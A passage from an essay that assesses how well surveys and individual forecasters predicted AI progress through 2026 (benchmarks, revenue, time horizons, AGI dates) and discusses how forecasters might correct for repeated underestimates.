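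Respondents with short and long timelines were about equally accurate, so a good record in this survey isn't evidence for either kind of timeline. Anyone deciding whom to believe about AGI has to examine how each person gets from a benchmark score to a date, which is where Lifland and Erdil disagree.

However, the survey covered a fairly narrow range of views. AI Digest recruited mostly through X and its own newsletter. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and ninety percent expected this by 2040. Most of the "longer" timelines were therefore dates in the 2030s, so the result is very little evidence of how well someone who expected 2070 would have done.

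The forecasts were less accurate for measures other than benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the combined figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold in 2025.

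Respondents overestimated public concern, however. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the share rose only from roughly 0.4% to about 0.6%. Some respondents had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push it above 5%.

Respondents also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They put the chance of a higher rating at 60% for hacking and 65% for acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. They put it at only 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Many had reasoned that AI wouldn't invent new threats, and overlooked how much it could help a beginner with known ones.

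### What the expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists.

In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then. AI passed 90% by September 2026, so over three-quarters of the experts had expected that score several years too late.

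In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The experts' median forecasts were 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

The benchmark had only 15 hard problems at that point, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% meant it had solved five, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. According to a note appended to the institute's write-up, four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI could already do, although the best score by a single model had jumped from one to five. The experts were too cautious, but AI hadn't really made four years of expected progress in a few weeks.

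Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon and the arrival of AGI.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| First AI to reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | |

When the survey opened, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel had expected this progress to take until December, but it took less than three weeks. A rough calculation from GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon suggests that its 80% horizon is about seven hours. If so, the 8-hour milestone could arrive more than three years before the experts' median forecast.

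None of this contradicts the experts' date of 2050 for AGI. They forecast about 20 years between AI that handles a day's software work and AI that outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation, and the early result tested only the first. The experts were also unsure of the date. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 25% chance of arriving after 2065.

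The forecasts are harder to interpret because the question was when most panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, so someone could give a late date because they expect colleagues to be stubborn. An earlier question caused more trouble. The institute first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected its report after readers commenting on its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, pointed out that panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario. An answer of 23% could come from a panelist who was almost certain of that share or from one who was guessing.

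### How far the panel moved

The institute hadn't asked panel members for AGI dates before, so there is no direct record of how their forecasts of those dates changed. But in the summer of 2025 it had asked them how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", rate 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10.

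Nine months later, the average forecast among experts who answered both times had risen from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Experts put a 35% chance on level 9 or above, up from 32% in the first survey.

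That is a small change for a period in which AI overtook several of the panel's own forecasts. It may still be reasonable, because fourteen years remained until 2040 and an expert who already expected AI to be as important as electricity had less room to raise their forecast. The scale also measures what society does with AI, which depends on more than AI's abilities.

The superforecasters' larger change fits their record. In the 2022 tournament they were much more sceptical about AI than the experts, and in 2025 they still tended to expect slightly less progress. By spring 2026 they expected both the 8-hour time horizon and AGI earlier than the experts did. In 2022, superforecasters gave about a 20% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, while the 2026 group's answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The definitions of AGI and the make-up of the groups differ, so the doubling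 is only a rough sign of how much superforecasters changed their minds.

The panel's AGI dates are also older than the year's most surprising results. The next two surveys, which ended in June and July, covered other subjects, and the highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* give no new AGI dates. It would be unfair to cite 2050 as the experts' response to the Navier–Stokes or Riemann proofs.

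### Todd's scoring and the surprise in mathematics

Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his forecasts fourteen months later. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that results were still within his ranges for three of his five formal forecasts. Progress on the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, was much faster than he forecast.

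Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Some of that rise probably came from repairs to the test. If about a third of the original problems had fatal errors, a system that solved 94% of sound problems would have scored only about 63% on the original version, still nearly double Todd's 32%.

Todd blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the faster trend didn't last. He also didn't appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

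Because a score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, a forecaster can instead extrapolate the odds of solving a problem. FrontierMath's best score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, so the odds doubled about five times. At that rate, the score would have reached about 90% by September 2026, very close to what happened. But OpenAI had announced about 24% for o3 in December 2024. From that starting point, the odds doubled only about once in 2025, and the same method predicts 55%. Forecasters reviewing past errors can easily find a rule that would have worked if they choose the starting point afterwards.

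Other forecasters did worse than Todd. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd forecast an 80% time horizon of six hours for the end of the year, which was about twice the panel's forecast and looks much more accurate. However, his revenue forecast may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

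Forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey by the research group AI Impacts. By Todd's account, their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries.

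AI Impacts ran three earlier surveys of this kind, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey shows that researchers' timelines can move quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2,778 researchers surveyed gave a median date of 2047 for human-level AI, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The expected wait fell from 38 years to 24. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

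The estimates of 2047 for human-level AI and 2054 for AI proving a famous theorem come from different surveys, but together they suggest that many researchers expected human-level AI first. The proof came first. A researcher who had expected the opposite could conclude that human-level AI must be very close, or that the expected order was wrong. The second conclusion seems safer, since the AI that proved the theorem still couldn't do many ordinary jobs. But it would be odd to leave the 2047 estimate unchanged, because someone who was wrong by nearly three decades about the task they thought was harder has reason to doubt their other estimates.

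### How the choice of forecasts changes the record

A different selection of forecasts makes people look far too optimistic about AI. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most publicized predictions. By early September five had come due, and the site counted only one as correct, the prediction of an IMO gold medal. The four it counted as wrong were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year.

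Bold claims attract attention because they are extreme, so a list of them will contain many overestimates. A survey about benchmarks is biased towards underestimates, because researchers choose benchmarks that AI is currently bad at but that developers want to improve on, and those scores are the most likely to rise quickly. Todd compared company leaders' statements with events and found the statements only a little too optimistic. Events the leaders expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

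Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 cover a wider range of tasks. In January, she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields and estimated the chance that AI could do each by the end of the year, at about 80% for the easier task and about 20% for the harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Verdict | Harder task (20%) | Verdict |
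|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a practised top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
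| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 IMO problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal or conference | Arguably done |

Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. With more than four months left, it had completed two or three easier tasks and arguably one harder one, which was somewhat ahead of schedule. Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Progress was far ahead of her predictions in mathematics but roughly on track in logistics and video.

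Cotra doesn't think she should automatically raise her probability of the most extreme outcomes, because she picked the tasks partly for being easy to specify, and AI does better on such tasks. A forecaster who updated only on the mathematics row would predict much too early a date for AI that can plan a wedding.

Forecasts about society have a poorer record than forecasts about technology. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into models that write notes to themselves and then into agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, and neither happened as he described. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*. The scenario's technical forecasts are roughly on track, but China hasn't centralised its AI laboratories, as it was forecast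 to do by mid-2026.

Political events can also come sooner than expected. In its June survey, the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

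### Whether to correct for past errors

By conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster who knows that their method underestimates the pace of progress should correct for it before the next surprise. But it is hard to tell whether past underestimates came from the method or from bad luck.

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster's usual method gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035, and a version corrected for slowness would give 45%. At first the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the method is slow, so their overall forecast is 33%. A slow method underestimates AI 90% of the time, compared with half the time for a sound one.

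| Evidence | Chance that the method is slow | AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts scored yet | 20% | 33% |
| Five underestimates with a single cause | 31% | 35% |
| Five independent underestimates | 83% | 42% |

The correction is small if all five errors had one cause and large if they were independent. Todd attributes them to a single change of pace in 2024, which supports the smaller correction. Most of the benchmark errors came from the same few generations of models, so a forecaster who counts each score as separate evidence will greatly overstate how much they have learned.

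But the surprises did not all come at once, and errors that continue after people have had a chance to correct them are better evidence of a slow method. Earlier results had given the panel reason to adjust, but it still underestimated results on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025 and METR's time horizon the following spring. In November 2026 Anthropic's rate of progress surprised even the AI Futures Project, which had already shortened its timelines in April. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up due to AI was about five months ahead of what *AI 2027* had projected.

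The case for an extra shift is weaker for anyone who has already made one. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both of his mistakes, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. AI Futures Project forecasts based on the new figure already include that correction, so shifting them again for the errors of 2025 would count the same evidence twice. As a group, the AI Digest respondents had no consistent error on benchmarks to correct.

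Extending the trend is often a better remedy than adjusting by feel. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that the best models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. They had probably done so by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The projection was late again, but by only about four months.

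A forecaster who decides to correct an AGI date still has to choose how. Suppose that in the spring of 2026 someone expected an 8-hour time horizon in 2030 and AGI in 2050, and the 8-hour result arrives in 2027. They could assume that they misjudged only this step, and move AGI three years earlier as well, to 2047. Or they could assume that they misjudged the pace of everything AGI requires. Since the first step took one year instead of four, they would then divide the whole 24-year wait by four, which gives 2032.

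Cotra's results suggest that moving to 2032 is too large a correction for this person, since AI was far ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but not in organising parties. But moving to 2047 is probably too small a correction if AI is now speeding up its own development, because faster research would shorten the later steps too. Someone whose scored forecasts were wrong mainly on checkable tasks should strongly correct their forecasts for those tasks, and should move their AGI date further only to the extent that they think progress on those tasks will lead to progress on the rest.
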